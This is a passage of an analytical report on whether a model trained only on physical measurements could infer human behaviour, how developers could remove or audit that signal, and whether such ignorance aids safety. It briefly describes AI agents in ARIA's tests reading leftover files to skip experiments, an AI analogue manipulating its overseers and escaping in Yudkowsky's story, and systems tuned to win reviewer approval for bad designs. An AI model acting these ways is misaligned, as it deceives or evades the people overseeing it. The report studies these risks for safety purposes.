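A model might develop an internal variable for someone's state of mind if its task required one. *RL agents Implicitly Learning Human Preferences* (Wichers, 2020) tested this in a small simulated world where an AI agent earned reward by collecting apples. If the agent took too many, a simulated human got angry and started taking them back. The agent could use an electric fence to scare the human off, but the fence reduced its reward, so the best strategy was to wait until the human was about to get angry before switching it on.

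Wichers then used only 50 labelled examples to fit a probe that predicted from the agent's internal activity whether the human was content. The probe's score is the chance that it rates a random moment when the human was content above a random moment when the human was discontented, so guessing gives 0.5. The probe scored 0.93, which fell to 0.79 when the human's raids did the agent no harm. It scored 0.6 when Wichers replaced the agent with an autoencoder, a network that only learns to compress and reconstruct the picture.

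So the agent learned more about the human when the human affected its reward. But this human was a short computer program that got angry after losing too many apples. The agent may have learned only to count the apples, since the count and the mood were nearly equivalent in that world.

A measurement-only model would be somewhere between the agent and the autoencoder. It has to predict future readings, so it benefits from tracking anything that will change them, including whether tomorrow is a working day. Inferring whether commuters like their jobs would barely improve its predictions. A strike would make that inference more useful for a day or two, but strikes are rare, and the fact that the trains have stopped would predict the readings about as well as any theory of why.

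### Many societies could leave the same record

Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if different values of it would produce different data, at least on average. Suppose h₁ and h₂ are two descriptions of how people live, and x is the whole record. After seeing x, a reasoner's odds between them should be

P(h₁ | x) / P(h₂ | x) = [P(h₁) / P(h₂)] × [p(x | h₁) / p(x | h₂)]

The first ratio on the right is the odds before seeing any data. The second compares how probable the record is under each description. If every possible record has the same probability under both descriptions, the second ratio is always 1, and the odds stay the same however long the record is. This is true of the commuting city and the dancing city for anyone who has only a seismometer.

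The model may still assign one description a higher probability than the others, but only because its prior did. A Solomonoff-style prior, for instance, gives more probability to societies that shorter programs can generate. There's no reason to expect real human customs to be the simplest ones that fit the data.

A model can still learn a lot, because it can confidently infer anything that all the descriptions that fit the data have in common. In every description that fits the NO2 data, for example, people burn less fuel on one day in seven, whatever the reason.

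With more instruments, a model could rule out more descriptions. Gas measurements can't distinguish a day of worship from a day without petrol, but a dense network of seismometers might detect crowds arriving at the same few buildings at the same hour every quiet day. A model could then infer regular gatherings. It would be much harder to infer what the crowd believes, because a weekly concert would shake the ground in much the same way.

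### Reading preferences from a tidy room

One experiment seems to show that a machine can infer what people want from physical evidence alone. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) starts from the observation that people have already arranged the places they live in to suit themselves. If a fragile vase is still standing in the middle of a busy room, people have probably been walking around it.

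Their method, Reward Learning by Simulating the Past, looks at a single snapshot of the room. It considers many possible sets of preferences that its occupant, Alice, could have. For each set, it works out all the ways she could have behaved before the snapshot and adds up the probabilities of those that end with the room as it is now:

p(s₀ | θ) = the sum of p(history | θ) over all histories that end in s₀

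Here s₀ is the snapshot and θ is a list of weights showing how much Alice likes or dislikes each feature of the room. The method looks for the θ that makes the snapshot most probable, with some preference for weights near zero.

To calculate these probabilities, it needs a theory of how Alice acts. Shah and colleagues assume that she usually chooses what she values most but sometimes makes mistakes, and that worse mistakes are rarer. More exactly, they assume that the probability of an action is proportional to e raised to the power of its value to her.

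Suppose Alice can cross the room by two equally long routes, one of which breaks the vase. If she doesn't care about the vase, it survives a crossing half the time. If a broken vase is worth −3 to her, it survives with probability 1 / (1 + e⁻³), or about 95%. One crossing is weak evidence, but after ten the vase would still be standing 61% of the time if she cares and 0.1% if she doesn't. An intact vase is therefore about 630 times as likely if she cares.

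In the published experiment, a robot is told to reach a purple door but is told nothing about a vase in its path. A robot that follows only the instruction walks through the vase, while one that also uses the inferred preferences goes around it.

The same paper also shows the limits of this evidence. If the room would look the same whether or not Alice likes the carpet, the snapshot contains no information about whether she does. In another test, a battery is gone and a toy train is running. Alice may have wanted the train to run or wanted to get rid of batteries. Either would explain the snapshot, so the method infers that she wanted both. It can also fail to detect that Alice cares about a vase if she had no reason to go near it, since the vase would have survived anyway.

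### What the method has to know beforehand

Shah and colleagues describe their assumptions as unrealistic. Their method is given an exact model of how the room works, including that vases break and don't mend, and a list of features to consider, including "number of broken vases". A measurement-only model might learn how the room works from physics. But the list of features is an outside label, because somebody had to decide that vases matter more than, say, the pattern of dust on the floor.

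The bigger problem is that the inference depends on a theory of how Alice acts. If she perversely tends to choose whatever she values least, and values a broken vase at +3, the vase survives exactly as often as before. An Alice who chooses ten times as carelessly but cares ten times as much also produces the same numbers. Nobody could tell these three Alices apart from the snapshot. Shah and colleagues get a single answer only because they had already assumed that Alice is fairly sensible, and roughly how sensible.

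The method needs a model of humans before it can infer their preferences, so it is weak evidence that a system could acquire such a model from nothing.

A capable measurement-only model could still guess at a preference. Suppose it noticed that cities burn the least fuel when the outside temperature is mild, and more when it is colder or hotter. It could reasonably guess that something there prefers to stay near that mild temperature and will use energy to do so. That preference is real, and the model would have found it without labels. But it could belong to people, greenhouse tomatoes or a hall full of computers.

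The method would also miss preferences that people never had to act on. Shah and colleagues give the example of oxygen in the air, which people want but didn't put there.

### The alien message and the falling apple

The best-known argument that a very intelligent reasoner could get around such limits is a short story, *That Alien Message* (Yudkowsky, 2008). Its humans stand for an AI, and the slow, unsuspecting aliens who are running them on a computer stand for us. Stars begin to flicker in a pattern aimed at Earth, one bit a second, then stop for ten years after about four million bits. Human civilisation, which is full of Einsteins, spends the decade analysing the bits and discovers that they form a picture of a five-dimensional world. After a few more pictures, it has worked out much of that world's physics. Much later, it manipulates the aliens who sent the pictures and escapes from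 their computer.

Yudkowsky argues that people badly underestimate how much evidence a small amount of data contains. He accepts that there is a limit to what can be inferred from it, but thinks that limit is far above anything human scientists have reached. In the essay's most famous example, a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity by the third frame.

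A computational physicist who writes as titotal replied in a 2023 essay on whether a superintelligence could deduce general relativity from a video of a falling apple. The video shows the apple speeding up at a steady rate. That fits Newton's theory of gravity, but it also fits a camera on an accelerating spaceship, or ground that pulls on everything. To reach Newton's theory, the AI would have to imagine an enormous mass off-screen, which seems less plausible than either alternative.

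Watching two apples wouldn't help. Under Newton's theory, the attraction between two 100-gram apples half a metre apart moves them only about a billionth of a metre in ten seconds. (titotal's figure is about ten times smaller because of an arithmetic error.) A gentle breeze pushes billions of times harder. Measuring this force takes equipment built for the purpose, as Henry Cavendish's was in 1798.

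Near the end of the essay, titotal reveals that its pictures of an apple and some grass are computer graphics. The software that made them contained neither Newton's nor Einstein's theory of gravity, so any AI that had "deduced" either theory from them would have been wrong.

### Where the two sides agree

Part of the dispute is about words. Yudkowsky says only that relativity would be among the hypotheses the AI was considering, while titotal argues against the claim that the AI would think relativity fairly probable. A reasoner that considers every computable world would already have relativity among its hypotheses before seeing an apple.

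titotal seems to be right about the apple, but three frames of video are a very poor guide to what a model could learn from decades of readings from thousands of instruments. titotal argues that returns diminish because the two-thousandth frame of an apple adds almost nothing to the earlier ones. A planet's archive is much less repetitive because it includes eclipses, volcanic eruptions, a pandemic lockdown and two hemispheres with opposite seasons, each of which changes some things and leaves others alone.

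Yudkowsky accepts that a bit can't convey anything about a quantity with which it has exactly zero correlation across all the worlds the reasoner considers possible. The humans in his story learn about the aliens' psychology from pictures, not from physics. After thousands of years of pictures, they see creatures moving objects and making signs with their tentacles to try to teach the word "rock". The aliens are communicating on purpose, and they later let the humans answer. A temperature archive contains no deliberate message and gives a model no way to reply.

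The story suggests that measurement-only models could probably learn far more physics from the data than people expect, and could learn about minds to the extent that minds have distinctive effects on the data.

### Ability isn't the main obstacle

Some people doubt that current AI could make the necessary inferences. In *LLMs can't jump*, Zahavy (2026) argues that language models lack a mechanism for inventing new explanations, and that compressing data can't account for discoveries like general relativity, where observations were scarce.

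That kind of doubt quickly becomes outdated. ARIA, a British research funding agency, built five virtual worlds with made-up laws of nature and let AI systems investigate them with simulated instruments. ARIA's *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 found all five rules of the chemistry world, and another model found every causal relationship in a second world. In the ecology, genetics and physics worlds, neither model found more than three of the five rules, but scores had risen sharply over the previous six months.

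Even so, ARIA's systems could design and run experiments to decide between two rules that explained the same readings. A model trained on an archive can't close a motorway for a day to see which vibration stops. It depends on a closure, such as the one for road repairs in Enshi, having happened while the instruments were running. If nothing in the archive separates two explanations, even a perfect reasoner couldn't use it to tell which is right.

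### Bodies are easier than minds

A perfect reasoner could infer more than a list of rhythms. People design lamps to shine at wavelengths human eyes can detect, and efficient lamps waste little energy on others. From detailed spectra of city lights, a model could guess that whatever lives there sees light between roughly 400 and 700 nanometres. Step rate depends on leg length and gravity, so the model could roughly estimate body size from footsteps picked up by a buried cable. Together with the preferred temperature, these inferences would give a rough description of an animal.

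From there, the model could use evolutionary reasoning to infer that animals that build cities probably live in groups, learn from others and compete for status. They probably also cheat sometimes and try to catch others cheating. Some of this may hold for any social species.

But from this the model would infer only the psychology of an average city-building animal, with a very wide spread. Manipulating people requires details, such as which promises sound suspicious to them and whom they trust. Suppose everyone in Milan became twice as easy for a polite stranger to fool. Fraud would go up and a few people would lose their savings, but the trains would still run from five in the morning and the seismometer's readings would look normal.

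### An estimate for each level

The ratings below are this report's own estimates, not published findings. They assume a very capable model trained on a large archive of satellite images, night lights, vibrations, air chemistry and weather. The archive is detailed enough to show individual cities. "With labels" means the model also receives maps, calendars and statistics, but no prose. "Near certain" means a probability above about 95%, "likely" means above about two-thirds, and "speculative" means well below half.

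| Level | Best evidence | Outside labels that supply the meaning | With labels | Without labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Something non-natural is present | Seven-day cycles in vibrations and NO2 | None, if the model has learned enough physics | Near certain | Near certain |
| 2. Where people are, and how many | Night lights, probes for population | Map, census | Near certain | Where: near certain. How many: speculative |
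| 3. Schedules | Rush hours, holidays | Calendar, timetables | Near certain | Busy and quiet times: near certain. Work or leisure: speculative |
| 4. Institutions | Clock changes, borders visible in light growth | Political map, dates of laws | Likely | That something coordinates people: likely. What it is: speculative |
| 5. Psychology | Preference for round numbers, holiday lighting | Surveys, records of choices | Average survey answers: likely. How to persuade someone: speculative | A few habits: likely. Beliefs and motives: speculative |

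The rating for head counts without labels is probably the least certain. A model could rank cities by activity, but to count people it would have to infer that the activity comes from separate individuals and how much each one contributes. Footsteps might reveal both in the few places where a sensor is close enough to a pavement.

The ratings also depend heavily on what the archive contains. If it held only global average temperatures, level 1 would drop to "likely" at best and the other levels would be close to hopeless.

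### What a little text would change

Even a few labels can be useful. Wichers needed 50 yes-or-no answers, or at most 50 bits. After training Tempov on an older census, Zheng and colleagues could update it for Malawi with 144 newer survey results. If a model has already sorted its data into the right groups, very few words are needed to name them. A one-page calendar with the public holidays marked would move "work or leisure" in the table from speculative to likely.

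Ordinary writing would reveal more, because the measurements could help a model decipher it. Suppose somebody leaves a local newspaper's weather column in the training data, and the model has guessed that the unfamiliar symbols are temperatures in whole degrees. If daily highs vary by about 4 °C around the seasonal norm, and each day resembles the last, each printed number provides about 3.6 bits of information. Finding the right place and date among 100,000 stations and 150 years takes about 32 bits, and matching ten unknown symbols to the ten digits takes another 22. In principle, a little over two weeks of weather reports would be enough to do both.

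After learning the digits, the model could use the measurements to work out the words that appear near the digits, such as those for rain and the days of the week. Some archives may already contain a few symbols that could be decoded this way. Airports paint a number at each end of a runway to show its compass direction in tens of degrees. A model with sharp enough images could learn to read those numbers by comparing them with the runways' directions.

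A capable system would probably use such scraps of information if it had them. In ARIA's early tests, some agents could see files left over from previous attempts and sometimes tried to read them instead of doing the experiments.

Level 5 would change the most, because measurements contain very little about what people believe or how they argue, and a page of letters to the editor is almost entirely about those things. A model probably couldn't learn the language from one page. With a few years of the whole newspaper, and the measurements to help connect words to what they refer to, "beliefs and motives" would go from speculative to likely.

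## Can the human signal be removed, and how could one check?

Removing information about human behaviour from physical measurements is much harder than keeping newspapers out of a training set. A developer could choose data that people have barely affected, or try to remove the human signal from ordinary data. Either way, some human signal will probably remain, which is called residual leakage.

### Data from before people, or far away from them

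Ice that is half a million years old can't depend on how people behave today. Antarctic ice cores go back at least 800,000 years, and the air trapped in them shows how carbon dioxide changed through several ice ages. Almost the only human signal left comes from people's choices about where to drill and how thickly to slice the ice. But the deepest layers blur centuries together, and there are no satellite images of clouds from that time, so a model trained on this record could learn about ice ages but not about thunderstorms.

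Using data from remote places excludes the human signal less reliably than using old data. Lead from Roman furnaces reached Greenland, and carbon dioxide mixes through the whole atmosphere, so a station at the South Pole records nearly the same rise as one in Hawaii. Remote data contain much less information about human schedules, but they still show that something unusual is happening.

Measurements of other planets and galaxies are probably the best option for avoiding human signals. A seismometer on Mars, for example, doesn't pick up traffic. The instruments can still add traces of human activity to the data, as the Tuesday gaps at Virgo and the microwave oven at Parkes showed, but shuffling short pieces of the data can hide some of this. The main drawback is that a model trained on Martian wind and distant galaxies could learn a lot of physics, but nothing about proteins, crops or next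 week's weather.

### A filter can leave a hole

A developer could try to remove the weekly cycle from a seismic record with a notch filter, which deletes narrow bands of frequencies. The filter would delete everything that repeats every 7 days, along with the faster repeats at 3.5 days, 2⅓ days and so on that give the weekly pattern its shape.

Filtering out the seven-day period removes the weekly cycle, but it also leaves an unnatural hole in the record at exactly seven days, because wind and waves cause some vibration at every period. The hole is itself a human signal, since the developer would have put it at six days if people had a six-day week, and a model could easily detect it. The developer could avoid this by deleting every period from 2 to 10 days, but that would also remove most passing storms.

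Averaging has similar problems. Monthly averages hide most of the weekly cycle, but some months have ten weekend days and others have eight. If working days are 1 dB noisier than weekend days, a month with ten weekend days will average about 0.07 dB quieter than a month with eight. Yearly averages remove nearly all of this difference, but they keep slow changes such as the twenty-year growth of traffic in Enshi.

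### Subtracting the city from the thermometer

Climate scientists have spent decades removing one human signal. When a town grows around a weather station, the station's thermometer shows local warming on top of any change in the global climate. MIT's *As cities grow around weather stations* explains that the simplest solution is to drop the urban stations. This works well because even highly developed regions have plenty of rural land, and urban areas cover only 3% of the United States.

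NASA's Goddard Institute for Space Studies (GISS) keeps the urban stations but corrects them. NASA GISS's *GISS Surface Temperature Analysis* describes how the software does this:

1. It uses satellite measurements of brightness at night to identify urban stations.
2. It combines the records of rural stations within 500 kilometres of each urban one, or within 1,000 kilometres if there are too few.
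3. It adjusts the urban station's long-term trend to match the rural one.
4. It drops stations and periods without enough rural data for the comparison.

The adjustment changes only the trend. Hansen (2001) describes the adjustment as two straight lines that meet in whichever year gives the best fit. Faster changes, such as the effect of a factory closing for a year, stay in the record.

This method removes people from one dataset with the help of another that is full of them. Any subtraction has the same circularity. If a reading is the sum of a natural part n and a human part h, the developer subtracts an estimate ĥ and is left with

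n + (h − ĥ)

To calculate ĥ, the developer needs a model of the human signal. Anything that model misses stays in the data.

Hausfather (2013) found that urban growth accounts for 14 to 21% of the rise in unadjusted minimum temperatures in American records since 1895. Homogenisation compares neighbouring stations and removes jumps and drifts that appear at only one of them. It removes nearly all of the urban signal from recent decades, but only about half of it from before 1930. RealClimate (2013) notes that there were far fewer stations then, so the process had fewer neighbours to compare. NASA GISS then applies its own correction, which removes most of what remains.

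The rural stations may not be free of human influence either. Hansen found modest signs of local human warming even in small towns, although errors in the records could explain them. Katata, Connolly and O'Neill argue in *Evidence of Urban Blending in Homogenized Temperature Records* that comparing stations with urban neighbours can mix some city warming into the corrected data.

A signal that nobody has identified is even harder to subtract. Until 2015, for example, nobody could have calculated how much the microwave oven contributed to the Parkes telescope's data. Radio astronomers often discard contaminated data instead of correcting it, but this can create another human signal, because if interference is more common during office hours, the gaps in the data will be too.

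### What would be left of climate science?

Scientists remove urban warming to measure global warming more accurately. A developer who wanted a record without human influence would have to remove global warming as well. People have caused essentially all of the warming since the late nineteenth century, so the cleaned record would have almost no long-term trend.

Subtracting the global average wouldn't be enough, because Sippel and colleagues could still detect the warming from differences between places. The developer would need climate simulations to estimate the human part of every reading, and any errors in those simulations would end up in the cleaned data.

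A model trained on the stripped data would have no direct evidence of how the real atmosphere responds to extra carbon dioxide, which is one of the main things people want from climate science. It would also lack data from some accidental experiments. Scientists use carbon from nuclear tests to measure how quickly plants absorb carbon, and they use the recovery of the ozone layer to test their understanding of its chemistry.

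The cost is much lower in some other fields. Seismologists who study earthquakes would be glad to have a record without traffic.

### Erasing a concept

A developer can also try concept erasure, which means removing chosen information, here about human behaviour, from the list of numbers that a model uses to represent its data. *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) shows exactly when this succeeds against linear probes, which can only multiply each number by a weight and add up the results.

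Let x be the list of numbers and let z be 1 on working days and 0 on rest days. No linear probe can predict z better than a constant guess if and only if

Cov(x, z) = 0

For a yes-or-no variable like z, zero covariance means that every number in x has the same average on working days as on rest days.

LEACE meets this condition while changing x as little as possible, measured by the average squared change. For a yes-or-no variable, its formula simplifies to

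r(x) = x − g × wᵀ(x − μ) / (wᵀg)

Here μ is the average of x, and g is the working-day average minus the rest-day average. The weights are w = C⁻¹g, where C is the covariance matrix of x. Hasselmann used the same formula to detect a climate signal. LEACE uses the formula to estimate how much of the human signal is in each reading, then subtracts that amount.

The formula also works on raw readings. Suppose a city seismometer is noisier on working days and a remote one isn't. Both have a standard deviation of 3 dB, and their noise has a correlation of 0.9. LEACE leaves the remote reading unchanged and replaces the city reading with its average plus 0.9 times the remote sensor's departure from its own average. This removes the difference between working days and rest days, but also the signal of any small earthquake that only the city sensor recorded. A network of hundreds of sensors would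 lose a much smaller share of its information, because LEACE removes only one combination of their readings.

### When weekends change the spread but not the average

A station might average 50 dB on both working days and rest days, but with a standard deviation of 3 dB on working days and 2 dB on rest days. The covariance between the readings and the type of day is already zero, so LEACE doesn't change the readings.

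A probe can still find the working week by using the squared distance of each reading from 50, which averages 9 on working days and 4 on rest days. If the readings follow a bell curve on each type of day, each reading contains about 0.04 bits of information about the type of day. This is about two and a half times as much as at the imaginary station, where working days were 1 dB noisier on average.

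The developer could add the squares to the list of numbers and apply LEACE again. But the signal could also be in the cubes, or in how the morning's reading relates to the afternoon's, and there is no natural stopping point.

Tests on pictures of faces show that a linear method can miss a lot. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) used LEACE to erase attributes such as high cheekbones from the embeddings of four image models. Its ranking score is the same kind that Wichers used, so guessing gives 0.5.

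| Test after erasure | Average score for the four models |
|---|---|
| Linear probe, same faces used to fit LEACE | 0.5 exactly |
| Linear probe, new faces | 0.54 to 0.55 |
| Small neural network, new faces | 0.86 to 0.90 |

The mathematics guarantees the first score, so that score is not evidence about new faces. The last score shows that most of the information remained.

### Can stronger erasers do better?

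In *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025), Saillenfest and Lemberger call erasure against nonlinear probes "largely an open problem". Their method tries to match the whole distribution of the data across groups, not just the average. At the station where only the spread changes, a developer could do this by shrinking each working day's difference from 50 dB by a third. But the developer would have to know which days were working days, and the change would also weaken the signal of any storm on those days.

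*Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) reports that earlier nonlinear methods still leak information they were meant to remove. Its method, Obliviator, trains a network to minimise a measure of dependence that is zero only when two variables are independent. In a limited sample, a sufficiently complicated function can find a pattern even in unrelated data. To avoid fitting these false patterns, Obliviator assumes that any real dependence is fairly smooth, so it may miss a very irregular signal.

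Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, go further and prove a guarantee about what their method keeps. An encoder network turns the data into a new representation, and a decoder network tries to reconstruct the data from that representation and the concept's true value. Since the decoder is given the concept, the representation doesn't need to contain the concept, and training penalises any dependence between them. The guarantee is that if the reconstruction is perfect and the representation is independent of the concept, the representation keeps all the other information.

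One test of erasure used short biographies and aimed to hide each person's gender but keep their profession. After erasure, a probe predicted gender correctly about 56% of the time, roughly chance for that dataset. Another probe could still identify the profession, out of 28, about 74% of the time. With the better version of Obliviator, at a similar level of erasure, profession accuracy was about 61%.

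The guarantee holds only if the concept being removed is independent of everything the developer wants to keep. That assumption is reasonable for the day of the week, because natural weather has no weekly cycle, but it is false for traffic, which depends partly on the weather. The method also needs a label for every training example, and nobody has labels for everything people do.

He and colleagues prove that when the concept being removed is related to the useful information, some leakage is unavoidable. Suppose people drive less when it rains, and a cleaned record contains information about rain but is independent of traffic. Anyone who learns from another source whether it rained can then learn something about traffic from the cleaned record. The only way to prevent this is to remove the information about rain too.

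### Adding noise

A developer can add random noise without modelling the human signal. At the imaginary station, adding fresh noise with a standard deviation of 30 dB to each day's reading cuts the evidence for the working week from about 6 bits a year to about 0.06.

This also works on signals that nobody has discovered. If the noise follows a bell curve, the information about people in each reading is at most

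½ log₂(1 + S/N) bits

where S is the variance of the human signal and N is the variance of the added noise. For a working week that makes a difference of 1 dB, S is 0.204 and N is 900, so the limit is also about 0.06 bits a year. No probe can get past this limit, however powerful it is. The developer only has to know how large the human signal could be, not what form it takes.

The added noise also hides natural signals. A storm that raises the vibration by 10 dB stands out by more than three standard deviations without the noise, but would stand out by only a third of one with it. More stations would help to recover the storm, but also the working week. A developer could preserve some natural information by adding only fake weekly cycles, but would need to know about the week to do so.

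Differential privacy is a formal guarantee, usually achieved by adding noise, that limits how much anyone can learn from including a particular person's data. He and colleagues point out that it still permits inferences from statistics about a whole population. A city's weekend pattern comes from a whole population, so differential privacy isn't designed to hide it.

### Replacing the Earth with a simulation

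A developer could train the model on a simulated Earth without people instead of on real measurements. Climate scientists' control runs already provide thousands of years of weather from such simulations. Some information about people would still get in through the programmers' choices, including any settings they adjusted to match observations of the real Earth.

The larger problem is that the model would learn the simulator's mistakes. For example, climate models underestimate how strongly the North Pacific responds to outside influences, and a model trained only on their output would have no data that could reveal the error. Adding real measurements would help correct such mistakes but would also bring back the human signal.

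### What researchers have achieved with text

Nobody seems to have published an attempt to remove information about human behaviour from a large scientific archive and train a capable model on the rest. The closest experiments removed a topic from text.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) on data filtered to remove material related to biological threats. Their strictest filter deleted every document that contained at least two terms from a list, which removed about 8% of the documents in the main training set. In a milder version, a classifier checked the flagged documents from the final stage of training and kept the ones it judged harmless.

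The filtered models did no better than chance on one test of the missing knowledge, and the researchers found no loss of unrelated abilities. Teaching the models the missing material afterwards was also hard, even with 10,000 training steps on about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words). But the filtered models could use a passage containing the answer when it was supplied with the question. A measurement-only model that receives a calendar after training could have the same weakness.

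Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medical text one token at a time, which let them keep the harmless parts of each document. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. When they removed whole documents instead, the model matched an unfiltered one trained with about one thirtieth of the computing power. The filter became more effective as the models got larger, though it slightly reduced their knowledge of biology.

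Even a small increase in the share of mislabelled tokens made the filter much less effective. Rathi and Radford could partly make up for a poor classifier by removing far more text, but this also made the models worse at other subjects.

A linear probe also separated medical from non-medical tokens almost as well in the filtered models as in unfiltered ones. Rathi and Radford think this is because the models can distinguish tokens they have trained on from tokens they haven't. The gap in the training data can therefore reveal which topic was removed, much as the gap a notch filter leaves in the spectrum reveals the length of the week.

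### Why measurements are harder to filter than text

Text comes in separate pieces, most with a recognisable topic, so a paragraph about viruses can be deleted without changing the next one about volcanoes. A seismometer combines vibrations from traffic and wind into a single number, so there is no separate traffic reading to delete. The biological filter could leave more than 90% of documents untouched, but nearly every reading in a city's seismic record contains some human signal.

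Text filters also benefit from existing tools that can recognise the topic. Rathi and Radford labelled medical text with help from language models far more capable than the ones they were training. No equivalent tool can recognise every human signal in a seismic record.

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works well for precise knowledge that comes from a small part of the training data. It seems to work less well for general tendencies that don't require particular facts, such as producing toxic text. Some information about people in measurement data is concentrated enough to filter. For example, the street plan of Milan appears in only a small share of satellite images, and a developer could remove those. But if the developer did this for every city, the missing areas would form a map of where people live. The working week affects too many readings to be removed by cutting out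 a small part of the data.

### How could a developer check?

There is no standard test for human information in a measurement-only model, but the work on erasure and filtering suggests how to build one:

1. Collect data on people and keep them out of training. They should cover all five levels of knowledge, from the length of the week to population, holidays, borders and survey answers.
2. Fit probes of increasing strength. Start with a linear formula, then try a neural network, and finally retrain the whole model to predict each human variable. Test them on regions and years that weren't used to fit them.
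3. Repeat the tests with outside labels, such as a calendar, and within groups of similar places or days.
4. Run the same tests on a control model with the same design, trained on a simulated Earth without people.
5. Add artificial human signals of known size to a copy of the training data, train another model on it, and find the smallest signal that the probes can detect.
6. For each human variable, report an upper bound, meaning the largest amount of information that the results can't rule out.

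The control model matters because people tend to build cities near coasts and rivers. A probe could therefore predict population fairly well from terrain alone, even if the measurements contained no trace of human activity. Only accuracy above what the probe achieves on the control model suggests a human signal. The simulation should match the real data in level of detail, instrument noise and gaps. Otherwise, the probe might score higher with the real data just because they show the coastline more clearly.

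Retraining can also measure how many fewer labelled examples the model needs than the control model. If the model can learn to recognise working days from 50 examples and the control model needs 5,000, the model had probably already learned most of the pattern.

A study by He and colleagues shows why it's important to test within groups. They used LEACE on chest X-rays to hide whether a patient had a chest tube, while trying to keep information about whether the patient had a collapsed lung. Among patients with the same diagnosis, a probe on the erased data could still detect the tubes, with a score of 0.77. Testing all patients together could have obscured this, because the probe's overall score was only 0.80. Someone who knew only the diagnosis could score 0.89, since doctors often treat a collapsed lung with a tube. Another erasure method made the tubes easier to detect within diagnosis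 groups than they had been in the original data.

The upper bound matters because a result of zero rules out less when there is less data. Suppose an auditor compares working days with rest days in one year of filtered data from the imaginary station and finds exactly the same average. With a daily scatter of 3 dB, the 95% margin of error is about 0.7 dB either way. A difference of that size would provide about 2.8 bits a year, nearly half as much as the unfiltered data. With thirty years of data, the margin would shrink to about 0.12 dB, and a difference of that size would provide about 0.09 bits a year.

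### Why a failed probe proves little

That upper bound applies only to a difference in averages. The station where weekends change only the spread would pass the same test, no matter how many years of data the auditor used.

A successful probe shows that the information is there, but a failed one tells the auditor only that this probe couldn't find this variable with the labels available. Belrose and colleagues note that the information a given family of probes can extract is only a lower bound on the mutual information. Similarly, O'Brien and colleagues note that a different attack might have worked better than the ones they used to try to restore missing knowledge.

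In the tests on faces, an auditor who tried only linear probes would have concluded that the attributes were almost gone. The small neural network detected more information about them than the linear probes did, and a larger network might have detected even more.

Even a perfect probe can't show what the model could recover with data it receives later. The shuffled readings would pass every test until someone supplied their original order. An auditor can repeat the tests with a calendar or a map, but not with every dataset the model might be given.

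Auditors also have to think of a variable before they can test for it. For example, an auditor would have had little reason to include the operating hours of two cement plants before researchers traced the tremors near the 2023 earthquake in Türkiye to those plants.

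## Would a model with less information about people be safer?

Developers can remove some information about human behaviour from measurement data, but they probably can't remove all of it, and they have no reliable way to check. How much that matters depends on what harms a model's ignorance of people would prevent. *Thoughts on Human Models* gives several reasons to want that ignorance, but each comes with a drawback.

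### Work that only looks good

Kumar and Garrabrant imagine an AGI that designs a mass transit system for a new city. Its developers first run it on data from made-up cities, and it produces plans that look sensible and come with plenty of supporting evidence. Whether the developers should trust these plans depends partly on how much the system knows about what people find convincing, because people are judging the plans.

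Suppose half of a system's designs are good, and reviewers approve 95% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones. About 90% of the approved designs are then good. A second system knows what reviewers look for, so they approve 60% of its bad designs, and still 95% of its good ones. If half of its designs are also good, only 61% of its approved designs are good. To match the first system's 90%, six in seven of the second system's designs would have to be good before review.

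Knowing about people also helps a model plan train services. A system that had never modelled a passenger might schedule connections so tight that everyone would have to run to make them. Kumar and Garrabrant accept that it's hard even to specify this task without modelling the people who will use the trains. So their argument works best for problems like protein folding, where the solution doesn't have to suit people's preferences.

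Ignorance doesn't make an audit fully independent either. If developers reject a bad design, adjust the system and try again, they are searching for something that passes. Suppose a broken system never produces a good design, and each bad one has a 10% chance of approval. After ten attempts, there is a 65% chance that at least one has passed. Kumar and Garrabrant call this repeated search outer-loop optimisation. They think it exerts weaker pressure than a system that aims for approval on every attempt. For example, if such a system's bad designs passed 60% of the time, its first would probably be approved.

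### When the system has a bug

If a programmer accidentally reversed the sign of a system's objective, the system would minimise what it should maximise. A system built to solve puzzles would then solve them badly, but one built to make people comfortable would use its knowledge of people to try to make them miserable.

Kumar and Garrabrant also worry that if an AI cares about people's welfare, someone who wants something from it can threaten to hurt those people. Another of their worries is that a very detailed model of a person might itself be able to suffer. A model that captures only that Milan is quieter on Sundays has far less detail than that.

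These arguments mostly concern the worst outcomes. A system that solved puzzles without limit could still take the land and electricity that people need to live, without knowing that they exist. Ignorance about people also causes accidents, because people describing what they want leave out a lot that another person would take for granted. Someone who asks for cheap fertiliser doesn't usually add that the factory shouldn't poison the river.

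### What happens to oversight?

Developers can train a system on its results or on its reasoning. If a system predicts the shape of a protein, a laboratory can measure the shape, so the training doesn't need anyone's opinion. But a system that gets the right results might be reasoning in a dangerous way, so many safety researchers also want people to judge the steps. The system then learns from those judgements what people consider good reasoning. This could be most of what a physics system ever learns about people, though it would add almost nothing for a system that writes advertisements.

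A developer who keeps a model ignorant of people may have to give up one of the main ways of controlling how it thinks. Its reasoning may also be stranger from the start. A language model learns much of its reasoning from human writing, whereas a system trained without any would have to discover how to reason through a long search, and could end up with methods that nobody understands. That would make it harder to use the transparency tools that Hubinger's STEM AI relies on.

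One argument for keeping a model ignorant of people is that this makes it easier to inspect. An inspector of a STEM AI has to tell thoughts about physics from thoughts about people. If the system is supposed to understand people, the inspector has to tell honest attempts to help them from attempts to manipulate them, and both involve predicting how someone will react. If inspection tools stay crude, inspectors might be able to make only the first distinction.

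Measurement data make it harder to check a model for thoughts about people. A model trained on ground vibrations needs some internal variable for the working week, so an inspector who banned every thought about people would have to reject it. The inspector would have to allow thoughts about rush hours and ban those about beliefs and motives. That still seems easier than detecting manipulation, but it takes more than checking whether the model represents people at all.

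People can also inspect a model without training it on their findings, so that it never learns what they object to. But if they scrap every version with alarming thoughts and train another, they will eventually keep a version whose thoughts merely look harmless, as with the transit designs.

### Can safety depend on keeping a secret?

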